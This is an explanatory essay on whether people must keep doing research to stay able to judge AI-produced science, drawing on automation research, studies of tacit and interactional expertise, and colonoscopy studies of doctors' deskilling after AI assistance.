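# How much science must humans keep doing to stay able to judge AI research?

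## What is the worry, and what would answer it?

Science depends on people who can judge research. Referees read papers before journals publish them, funding panels choose between proposals, and doctors and engineers decide which findings are solid enough to use. Nearly all of these judges learned by doing research, or work close to it, so nobody had a pressing reason to ask whether they could have judged as well without that experience. The question is pressing now because AI systems prove theorems, write software, analyse data and carry out a growing share of research, while people still judge the results. If judging research depends on skills that come from doing it, people may slowly lose the ability to judge as AI does more of the work.

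AI companies have gone furthest in handing their own work over to AI. Anthropic credits its model Claude with "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They still fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model.

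Academic scientists seem to hand over less. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about one request in three, and more often when the request called for more expertise. The chat logs don't show whether they accepted the other answers or checked them elsewhere.

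People are still responsible for research that AI helps produce. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that an AI system cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its contribution. The scientists who use such systems must therefore oversee them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the results. This requires a lot of judging, and more as the systems produce more. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

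Scientists disagree about the danger. *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* (Mol, 2026) lists "skill atrophy" among six problems that AI poses for academic science. *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化* ("With AI, will human research ability decline?") (母, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*, brings together researchers with opposite views. Ye Tao, an engineer in Beijing who combines data from several sensors, gives the example of a camera and a motion sensor whose clocks are out of sync. A researcher ought to ask where the error comes from, whether a gap of three milliseconds matters more than one of a few dozen microseconds, and whether to fix it in hardware or correct for it afterwards. Someone who simply asks an AI gets a method that works without asking when it would stop working.

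Chen Xiaole, a pharmacy researcher in Fujian, thinks research ability will evolve rather than decline. Chen used to spend weeks or months isolating a single peptide, a short chain of amino acids. Chen points to a Chinese team that used AI to help screen several thousand peptide sequences and took only 20 of the 96 strong candidates into the laboratory.

### The argument in four steps

Ye and Chen are partly talking past each other, and it helps to set the worry out as an argument:

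1. Judging research takes skill, of a kind that people acquire by doing research.
2. People keep that skill only if they go on practising.
3. AI takes over the work that gave them the practice.
4. Nothing else supplies the practice, or does the judging in their place.

It follows that people will lose the ability to judge AI research while they are still responsible for judging it. This conclusion depends on all four steps, and each can be doubted for different reasons.

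The claim that judging research takes the skills of doing it is the easiest to accept without noticing. Judging and doing are different activities, so the argument needs a link between them. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible link. People with long experience in a laboratory often sense that something is off, because the data are suspiciously tidy or a plotted curve bends the wrong way, but they cannot fully explain how they know. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. If good judging depends on it, a clever reader who has never worked in a laboratory will miss things that no textbook lists. The claim therefore depends on whether people can judge research they could not do themselves.

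The worry assumes that people lose skills they stop practising, a problem other professions have had to face. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, when the system was no longer available, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study only partly supports this claim, because forgetting how to carry out a procedure is different from failing to notice that someone else's accounts look wrong. We also need to know roughly how much practice maintains a professional's skills, and which skills fade first.

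Whether AI removes the practice can be observed directly, and most observations so far come from medicine and programming. The best-known case is a Polish study in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in fewer of their unassisted colonoscopies after an AI tool was introduced. This step of the worry can be tested by asking whether experienced doctors lose skill when AI helps them and whether people who learn with AI become able to find its mistakes.

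Critics can attack either half of the argument's last step. One reply is that people can get their practice some other way, through exercises, simulators or protected time, so we need to ask what has been proposed and whether it would work. The bolder reply is that human judges matter less than the argument assumes, because a computer or another AI can do the judging. Some early evidence supports this. According to The Decoder, Anthropic examined 129 moments when its human developers had taken a poor detour in their research. Its model Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, up from 51% for a model six months older. But the sample includes only moments when people went wrong, so it doesn't show how often the model would have gone wrong where people did well.

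Another problem is shared error. *The Industrialization of Research* asks who catches the mistakes when the systems that produce results and the systems that validate them have the same biases. The bolder reply therefore depends on what is left to judge after a computer has checked a mathematical proof, and on what human judges add when AI is better than they are.

### Bainbridge's control room

The core of the argument appears in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

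Taking over an automated process requires skill that fades without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings back and forth around the target. Because automation removes the daily practice, an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be no better than a beginner. Yet operators must still handle the rare cases where something has already gone wrong, which require more skill than usual.

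Bainbridge argued that knowledge depends on practice too. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand much of it or remember it for long. Bainbridge also observed that the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had previously run plants by hand. The new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

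Chen is optimistic, but learned to identify peptides by working through their fragments one at a time, and uses that experience to judge whatever the screening software proposes. A student who starts with the software may judge just as well, but we can't infer that from Chen's career.

Monitoring is also difficult. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the operator must judge a computer that the company installed because it made better decisions than the operator. The operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only ask whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was too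 poor to make the decisions, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by.

The paper is mostly reasoning, backed by small studies of operators, and it does not measure whether automated plants had more accidents. Some of the problems it describes arise because operators have little time, and these apply less to research. Operators sometimes came to the control room 15 or 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, whereas a referee can take weeks over a paper, rerun the code and ask a colleague. But a false finding can go unnoticed in the literature for years, while people will sooner or later notice a plant that is out of control. The problems that matter for judging AI research do not depend on speed. They are the fading of unused knowledge, the reliance on an older generation's skills, and the difficulty of monitoring a machine that does the job better than the monitor.

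As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them a simulator. The most successful automation might need the most spending on training, because its operators would rarely have to step in.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Medicine has names for three ways a person can end up without a skill. The physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol present them together in an October 2025 *Lancet* article, which HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) excerpts.

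*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work that exercised it. For example, a statistician who fits models by hand might spot a suspicious pattern in the leftover errors at a glance. After five years of letting an AI fit and check the models, the same statistician might miss that pattern.

*Never-skilling* means never acquiring a skill because a tool did the work that normally teaches it. A doctoral student who has always had an AI clean the data never sees what raw measurements in their field look like, and so has no sense of what reasonable data look like.

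*Mis-skilling* means learning wrong habits or beliefs by accepting a tool's errors. Suppose a reader uses a model to explain a paper and reads in its output that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the finding is a fluke. This is wrong, because a p-value is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if there were no real effect. If the reader accepts the error, they will confidently misread p-values in later papers.

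The obvious way to look for any of these is to test how well a person does the task without the AI tool. One such test may not be enough. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that a doctor who has badly lost a skill and a doctor who never had it can fail in the same way. Greengrass predicts that the doctor who once had the skill would relearn it faster, but this prediction rests on general research into memory and has not yet been tested in doctors who use AI. The right remedy depends on which problem a person has. A refresher course might restore the statistician's skill, while the student would need the training they never had. Extra practice could even make things worse for the reader with the wrong idea of a p-value, unless somebody corrects the idea first.

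Greengrass adds that never-skilling can affect experienced people too. A senior doctor who meets an unfamiliar disease is a novice in dealing with it, and is also likely to want the AI's help. People may therefore rely on AI most in the cases that would have taught them most. Greengrass offers this as a proposition to test. If it holds for scientists, it would weaken their ability to judge AI research, much of which will be new to everyone.

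### What "judge" and "how much" mean

Judging a result can mean checking whether it is correct, weighing how important it is, or deciding whether to act on it. Sometimes people can do one of these without being able to do the others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that passed its computer check as about 17 million lines of code with no readable paper. Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was correct before they knew what ideas it contained.

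Correctness is rarely as easy to check outside mathematics. Bisht and colleagues contrast mathematics, where a proof-checking program responds within seconds, with the search for new materials, where trying to make a candidate in the laboratory can take months and someone must then interpret the result. A person who checks that kind of work needs to know how experiments can produce misleading results.

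Judging how important a finding is requires a sense of what the field needs. *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, published in The Transmitter, calls this task filtration and distinguishes it from validation, which means confirming that an analysis supports its conclusions. According to the article, both tasks stay with people only until readers trust AI more than they trust other humans. Deciding whether to act on a finding raises further questions. A hospital that changes a treatment has to ask what happens if the finding is wrong and who will answer for it. A hospital board could be good at answering those questions and still be unable to find an error in the statistics.

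"How much science" is just as ambiguous. It could mean how much practice one person needs, in hours or cases a year, how many practising people a field needs, or which parts of the work people must practise, whatever the hours. If a field needs *N* judges and each must spend *h* hours a year on their own research, the field has to set aside *N* × *h* hours a year. With invented figures of 300 judges and 200 hours, that comes to 60,000 hours, roughly the working time of 35 full-time researchers. This would be a small share of a large field's working time. However, the sum covers only people who are already competent, and a field must also train their successors, who will need far more than 200 hours each. How many practising scientists a field needs to renew its expertise is therefore a separate question from how much practice each one needs to stay competent.

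Which parts of the work humans keep may matter more than either number. In 母's feature, Ye would let AI do the first sift of the literature and help with code and tidying data, provided that people review the output. Researchers would still choose the problem and method, and judge what an experiment can prove. This would spare researchers drudgery, but they may need that routine work to maintain their judgement. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. The tacit knowledge that Bisht and colleagues describe, such as which measurements show signs of a known fault in the experiment, comes from routine laboratory work.

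Luo Tao, a hydraulic engineer in the same feature, sees something like this in graduate students who ask an AI for a thesis topic. The "innovations" it suggests mostly rearrange existing work. The good problems in Luo's field, a type of concrete used in dams, tend to start with an odd crack or a set of readings that makes no sense, and the people who notice these have spent time on the dam or at the test bench.

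## Can people judge research they could not do themselves?

For many problems, a person can check an answer without knowing how to find it, although Luo's example suggests that a good judge of research has to be a practitioner.

### Checking is often easier than finding

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. The obvious way to factor 8,633 by hand is to divide it by each prime number in turn, and the first to divide it exactly is the 24th prime, 89. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97. The gap widens as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible, and much of the internet's security depends on this. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable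 where checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Someone who could never have factored the number can use a machine that is usually wrong and discard the wrong answers.

Not all research is as easy to check as factoring. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples that range from easy to hard to check. Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. Following someone else's data-processing program and confirming that it works can take as long as writing it. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

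Some research results, like the factors of a large number, are hard to find but quick to check. If an AI finds a way to pack eleven small hexagons into a larger one, a reader can measure whether they fit. A counterexample to a conjecture is often quick to check too, and a program can check the steps of a formal proof. But it may be very hard to confirm that the eleven hexagons could not fit into a smaller outer hexagon.

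A clinical finding has no quick test. A reader can check the arithmetic in a report of a drug trial, but cannot tell from it whether the nurses had guessed which patients were getting the drug, or whether the sickest patients had dropped out. Somebody has to run another trial to check the finding independently.

The choice of a statistical model is also difficult to check because rerunning the code cannot expose a mistaken choice. Suppose researchers compare patients who took a heart drug with patients who did not, and adjust for blood pressure measured after the treatment. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, the adjustment hides part of its effect. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same number, because the code does exactly what the researchers intended.

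Claims that a system is safe are harder still to judge, because they cover cases that nobody has tried. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* uses a standard example from computer science. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking tends to get hard when a claim must hold for every input, especially when an adversary is searching for an exception. Even after an AI system has given a thousand harmless responses, a single dangerous one would refute the claim that it never gives them. Wei's list includes a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write. Any layperson can quickly see that the site works, but not whether it would protect passwords from an attacker.

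People tend to choose problems whose answers they can check, so everyday experience may make checking look easier than it is. AI developers tend to choose such problems too. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. If that is right, AI will be strongest where people need the least skill to judge its work, and people will do most of their judging where there is no quick test.

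People judging research will also need to understand its method. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that researchers can verify only methods they understand. Someone who cannot program cannot properly check a simulation, however plausible an AI makes it sound. In a first-hand account from Boston University (2026), the writer asked colleagues for help with AI-written software, but they were computational biologists with little background in software development. Together they spot-checked the output and never examined the code that produced it.

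However, understanding a method is a weaker requirement than being able to carry it out. Heidari and Mohseni accept that researchers may learn an unfamiliar method with an AI's help. Whether people need hands-on experience to judge research depends on how much of that understanding they can get from reading and conversation.

### What the laser papers left out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the classic reason to think that reading is not enough. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he argued that people know more than they can put into words. We can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but we cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Bisht and colleagues apply the idea to research on battery materials. Practitioners know which reagents vary between suppliers and which published recipes need an adjustment that nobody wrote down. They also know that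 a measurement of how well a material conducts ions can reflect the shape of the sample rather than the material. A reader who has never made such a measurement would not know to check whether an impressive number came from the sample's shape.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how this kind of knowledge moves between laboratories. The TEA laser was a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was small and cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

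Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Even then they often failed at first, because the people with working lasers did not fully know why the lasers worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found this machining impossible. A third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

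Secrecy explains part of this. Scientists published the early articles mainly to claim that they had been first, and competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. One scientist admitted to telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The papers could therefore have included some of the missing knowledge, and Collins did not rule out that someone might one day build the laser from publications.

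More recent evidence also suggests that some of this know-how could be written down but hasn't been. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which chemists trained a machine-learning model on failed attempts to make new compounds. Laboratories don't normally publish such failures. The model chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists did.

Seeing whether a finished TEA laser worked took far less skill than building one, so the study does not show that only builders could judge it. Experience did matter for working out *why* a laser worked. A member of the Canadian laboratory looked at a laser built elsewhere and saw that its success depended on the inductance of the transformer, an electrical property that people thought insignificant at the time. This person said that only previous experience had made it possible to see this.

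Some experts also misjudged the laser. Its inventors went ahead despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not possibly work. A journal then rejected their first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Collins later provided the best-known evidence that people can judge research without being practitioners. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group, including other sociologists, and went to nearly all their conferences. These physicists look for tiny ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. Collins could not do their calculations, help build their detectors or contribute to their papers, but he found he could discuss the physics with them much as they discussed it with each other.

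Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss a field as its members do without being able to do its work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that people can acquire a complete understanding of a practice by immersing themselves in the conversation of those who practise it. Someone who learns about tennis this way will not be able to play, but may understand the game well enough to make technical judgements as good as the players' own. The strongest form of the claim is that no test using language alone could tell such a person from a practitioner.

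*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes interactional expertise as the medium of communication in peer review and on review committees, where people often assess work outside their own specialty. If this is right, a lot of judging already relies on interactional expertise.

The best-known test of the idea was an imitation game, described in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions. Collins, who is not a physicist, and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists in the field then read both sets of answers, without names, and tried to identify which came from Collins. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist. The physicist Rivelles (2006) called the questions "not trivial";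 one was about the sensitivity of a spherical detector.

The result shows that someone who could not do the physics could explain it well enough to satisfy people who could. The test did not check whether Collins could find errors, since nobody gave him a flawed paper and asked him to find the mistake. He could not have caught a wrong calculation by reworking it, because he could not do the calculations. The test also had only seven questions and one participant, who was unusually committed.

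In 2015 Collins ran a larger version that is more informative about judging, because people also marked the answers. Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work each answered eight questions. The markers saw the answers in random order and scored each one from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum total of 32.

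| Who marked the answers | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Astronomers' and astrophysicists' answers | Social scientists' answers | Collins's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| A physicist from another specialty | 25 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
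| A second physicist from another specialty | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |

The gravitational-wave physicists clearly separated people who knew the field from people who did not, and so did Collins. The two social scientists with no connection to the subject gave everyone about the same mark. One of the outside physicists did little better, so general training in physics did not guarantee the ability to judge this specialty. The astronomers and astrophysicists also did badly, with an average just above "unconvincing". The best of them had picked up the subject from seminars, popular articles and papers read for peer-review committees. The groups were so small that one or two different markers could have changed the results, but they suggest that a judge needs long contact with the specialty and may not need to practise it.

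Collins made a revealing mistake on a question about which sources of noise a detector avoids by being underground. He was sure that the physicists had got it wrong, but after many inquiries he discovered that they were right and his own answer was ten years out of date. He had learned that the main problem was wind changing the density of the air, which a shallow tunnel would solve. Physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered much more, and escaping those means going much deeper. Collins had drifted away from the field and missed the change. A referee in the same position would have confidently marked correct work as wrong.

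He had also lost much of what he calls domain-specific discrimination, the ability to judge how seriously to take a claim by knowing who is making it. In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist whose earlier reports of gravitational waves had been discredited, published a paper claiming that the waves coincided with bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like a possible Nobel-winning discovery, but none of the physicists Collins asked had read it, because Weber no longer had any credibility with them. By 2015 Collins could no longer make many judgements of this kind. When the first real detection arrived that September, he knew only about 20 of the 45 people whose emails he saved over the first two days. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. Getting to know a community takes years, whereas one conversation might be enough to fill a technical gap. Such judgement may also be less useful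 for AI research, where the same model can produce excellent papers and bad ones.

Interactional expertise is therefore a real alternative to doing research, but it is hard to acquire and maintain. Collins needed roughly a decade of intense contact with physicists to acquire it, and it faded when the contact did. Collins and Evans also call it parasitical, because it depends on conversation with people who still do the work. A whole field could not rely on it, because there would be no researchers left to learn from.

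### Does routine work teach judgement?

Most scientists learn to judge research as juniors, by doing work that somebody more senior has given them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives the example of a senior scientist who asks a junior colleague to run a set of simulations and interpret the results. The senior scientist gets the result, and the junior learns to recognize what needs closer checking. In a few years, the junior may need that skill to supervise others or review an AI's simulations.

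*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds preparing samples, inspecting data and writing code to the tasks that teach juniors in this way. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that juniors who delegate the planning of experiments may never learn what makes evidence decisive, and that those who let an AI answer the referees may never learn to reason from criticism. Chirag Shah argues in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* that referees likewise learn to recognise a promising but flawed approach through years of practice and mistakes.

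This argument is based on experience rather than measurement. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) sorts social science tasks by how much tacit knowledge they need. Running regressions and making charts need the least, and finding new questions needs the most. It is therefore not obvious why people who stop running regressions should lose their judgement. The most likely reason is that an easy task can still teach something. A student who has run several hundred regressions has seen what happens when two variables measure nearly the same thing, or when somebody has typed 999 for a missing age. But the student may have learned most of that from the first fifty, and the argument leaves open how much routine work is enough.

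Some scientists think expertise can instead shift toward evaluating AI. Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, argues that scientists who use AI models don't necessarily need to know how to program one from scratch, but do need to understand how the models are designed and tested, evaluate them rigorously and challenge outputs that may be wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists new work of this kind, including designing evaluations and investigating failures, and compares AI to laboratory instruments. Experimental scientists know enough about their equipment to judge whether it suits their purpose, without understanding every transistor in it.

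Few researchers now compute by hand what their statistical software computes, and hardly anyone thinks this has made them unfit to judge a paper. Heidari and Mohseni argue that when researchers stopped doing such tasks, other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, still understood the work and could be questioned about it. But AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it, and it can take over the checking as well.

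Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, want assessment to reward researchers for choosing good questions and recognising failure. But they doubt this is enough, because AI can also write convincing critiques and justifications. They would test how researchers respond when an assumption changes or a replication fails.

Both sides want scientists who can test and interpret results, but they disagree about whether people can learn to do this without the routine work. Neither Noble's nearly thirty years in medical image analysis nor Chen's career can settle this. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) has a similar gap. It imagines scientists directing AI systems and answering for their work, but acknowledges that this depends on a continued supply of experts who have developed their intuitions by working on difficult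 problems themselves. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, warns that replacing junior work could reduce supervised practice, but adds that automating routine tasks could free up time for mentoring and harder science.

Collins's case suggests that people can learn a good deal about interpreting research without doing it, if they spend years among people who do. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn to find faults in experiments or programs that way.

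### Judging tasks, from least hands-on skill to most

The order below is an inference from these cases, and nobody has measured it. It ranks tasks by how much hands-on skill a judge needs, not by how long they take or what they cost.

1. *Checking an answer that comes with a quick test*, such as the factors of a number. The judge has to understand the question and run the test, but needs to know nothing about how anyone found the answer.

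2. *Checking a paper for mechanical errors*, such as references that don't exist or percentages that don't add up. The rules are explicit, so a careful outsider can follow them. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do this openly in peer review.

3. *Deciding whether to act on a finding that others have checked.* Like a hospital board, the judge needs experience of weighing consequences more than experience in a laboratory.

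4. *Judging whether a finding matters to its field.* Interactional expertise can be enough, because recognising a good question is usually easier than thinking of one. But the judge needs years of contact with the field and must keep it up, as Collins's outdated answer shows.

5. *Checking whether the method suits the question and the code does what it should.* A bad analysis can run smoothly and give a believable number. To catch it, the judge usually needs to have used similar methods, and to be able to redo the parts that look doubtful.

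6. *Judging whether the data mean what the researchers think they mean.* This depends on knowing how instruments and samples mislead people, much of which never reaches the published papers. The laser builder who noticed the transformer had this kind of knowledge.

7. *Judging a claim that nothing will go seriously wrong*, such as a claim that an AI system is safe. A list of known faults is not enough, because the dangerous one may not be on it. People probably learn to imagine new failures mainly by building systems and watching them break, and even a judge with a great deal of that experience can miss one.

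## Do experienced doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

If the harder kinds of judging need hands-on skill, it matters whether people who have that skill lose it when AI helps with their work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, because clinics record what each doctor finds, and doctors in several countries have recently worked both with and without AI.

### What the AI does during a colonoscopy

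In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. Adenomas are easy to miss because the camera produces 25 to 30 images a second, around 50,000 per procedure, and a growth may be recognisable in only a few of them.

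The AI analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining. Some systems also make a sound. The doctor then decides whether the box marks a real polyp and what to do about it. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer it and expose the whole lining.

Clinics use the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, to measure how well the doctor searches. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. AI raises the rate while it is switched on. The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a 2025 analysis of 28 randomised trials in which the average relative increase was 20%, which would take a doctor from 25% to 30%.

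### The fall in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who use AI perform when it is off. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. After the introduction, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI with unassisted ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool.

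Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. After AI was introduced, they did so in 145 of 648 procedures on days without it, or 22.4%. A fall of six percentage points means doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

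The patients in the two periods differed slightly, so the researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether the patient had alarming symptoms. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 31% lower after the AI was introduced, with an odds ratio of 0.69 and a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they worked without it.

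Another possible explanation is that the extra patients seen in the second period had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the four centres with spare capacity. They took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

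The results from the days *with* AI make this harder to dismiss. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 procedures, or 25.3%. If AI raises detection by a fifth, doctors who started at 28.4% should have reached about 34%. Either the patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become so much worse at searching that AI could not make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They add that, if it is right, many trials have overstated the benefit of AI, because the unassisted doctors in those trials were also doing worse than they used to.

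The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. It is more likely that a few doctors had an unusually good first period and then returned to a more typical rate. The centre with the highest rate before AI, 39.7%, also had the largest fall. In a later reply to letters about the paper, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

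### No clear loss in Norway or Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

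| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84). Their final rate of 36.3% was still above their starting rate by about half of that gain, mostly because the mix of doctors had changed. Three doctors with below-average rates did 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies before AI, but only 56 of the 476 at the end. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), so there was no sign of a lasting gain or loss. For the experienced doctors it was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Three of them had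 higher rates at the end than at the start, and three had lower rates.

This does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23% for the experienced doctors, and 0.79 would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27% for the less experienced doctors. The Norwegian data therefore allow a loss of about five percentage points in both groups, nearly as large as the fall in Poland, though they make a collapse in skill unlikely.

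It may also have been a weak test for the experienced doctors, because AI made no visible difference to them even when it was on. Some doctors disliked the sound, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced ones may have been reluctant to use the tool effectively. If these doctors largely kept searching as before, the AI never took over any of their work, and we should not expect removing it to reveal a loss of skill.

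Doctors at one hospital in Japan worked both with and without AI from 2021 to 2023. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed AI in half of the hospital's endoscopy rooms. They then matched patients from the two kinds of room on characteristics such as age and sex, which left 2,356 patients in each group. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference report on the same data, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of patients with AI and 32.4% without it.

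That gap measures how much the AI helped, so it cannot show whether anyone lost skill. To check, the researchers tracked the doctors' unassisted procedures over time with a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when the doctor does not. If the score drifts far enough, performance has become better or worse than a set standard. Neither group of doctors declined in their unassisted work. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI did better than the standard, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

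The finding of no decline is slightly weaker than it sounds, because a doctor who starts far above a standard can get worse and still meet it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the results reassuring but points out that they come from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI. It also mistakenly attributes the fall in the Polish study especially to less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

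### Why the studies may disagree

Yuichi Mori, a physician-researcher at the University of Oslo, co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian papers and the Japanese conference report, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. He told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the phenomenon.

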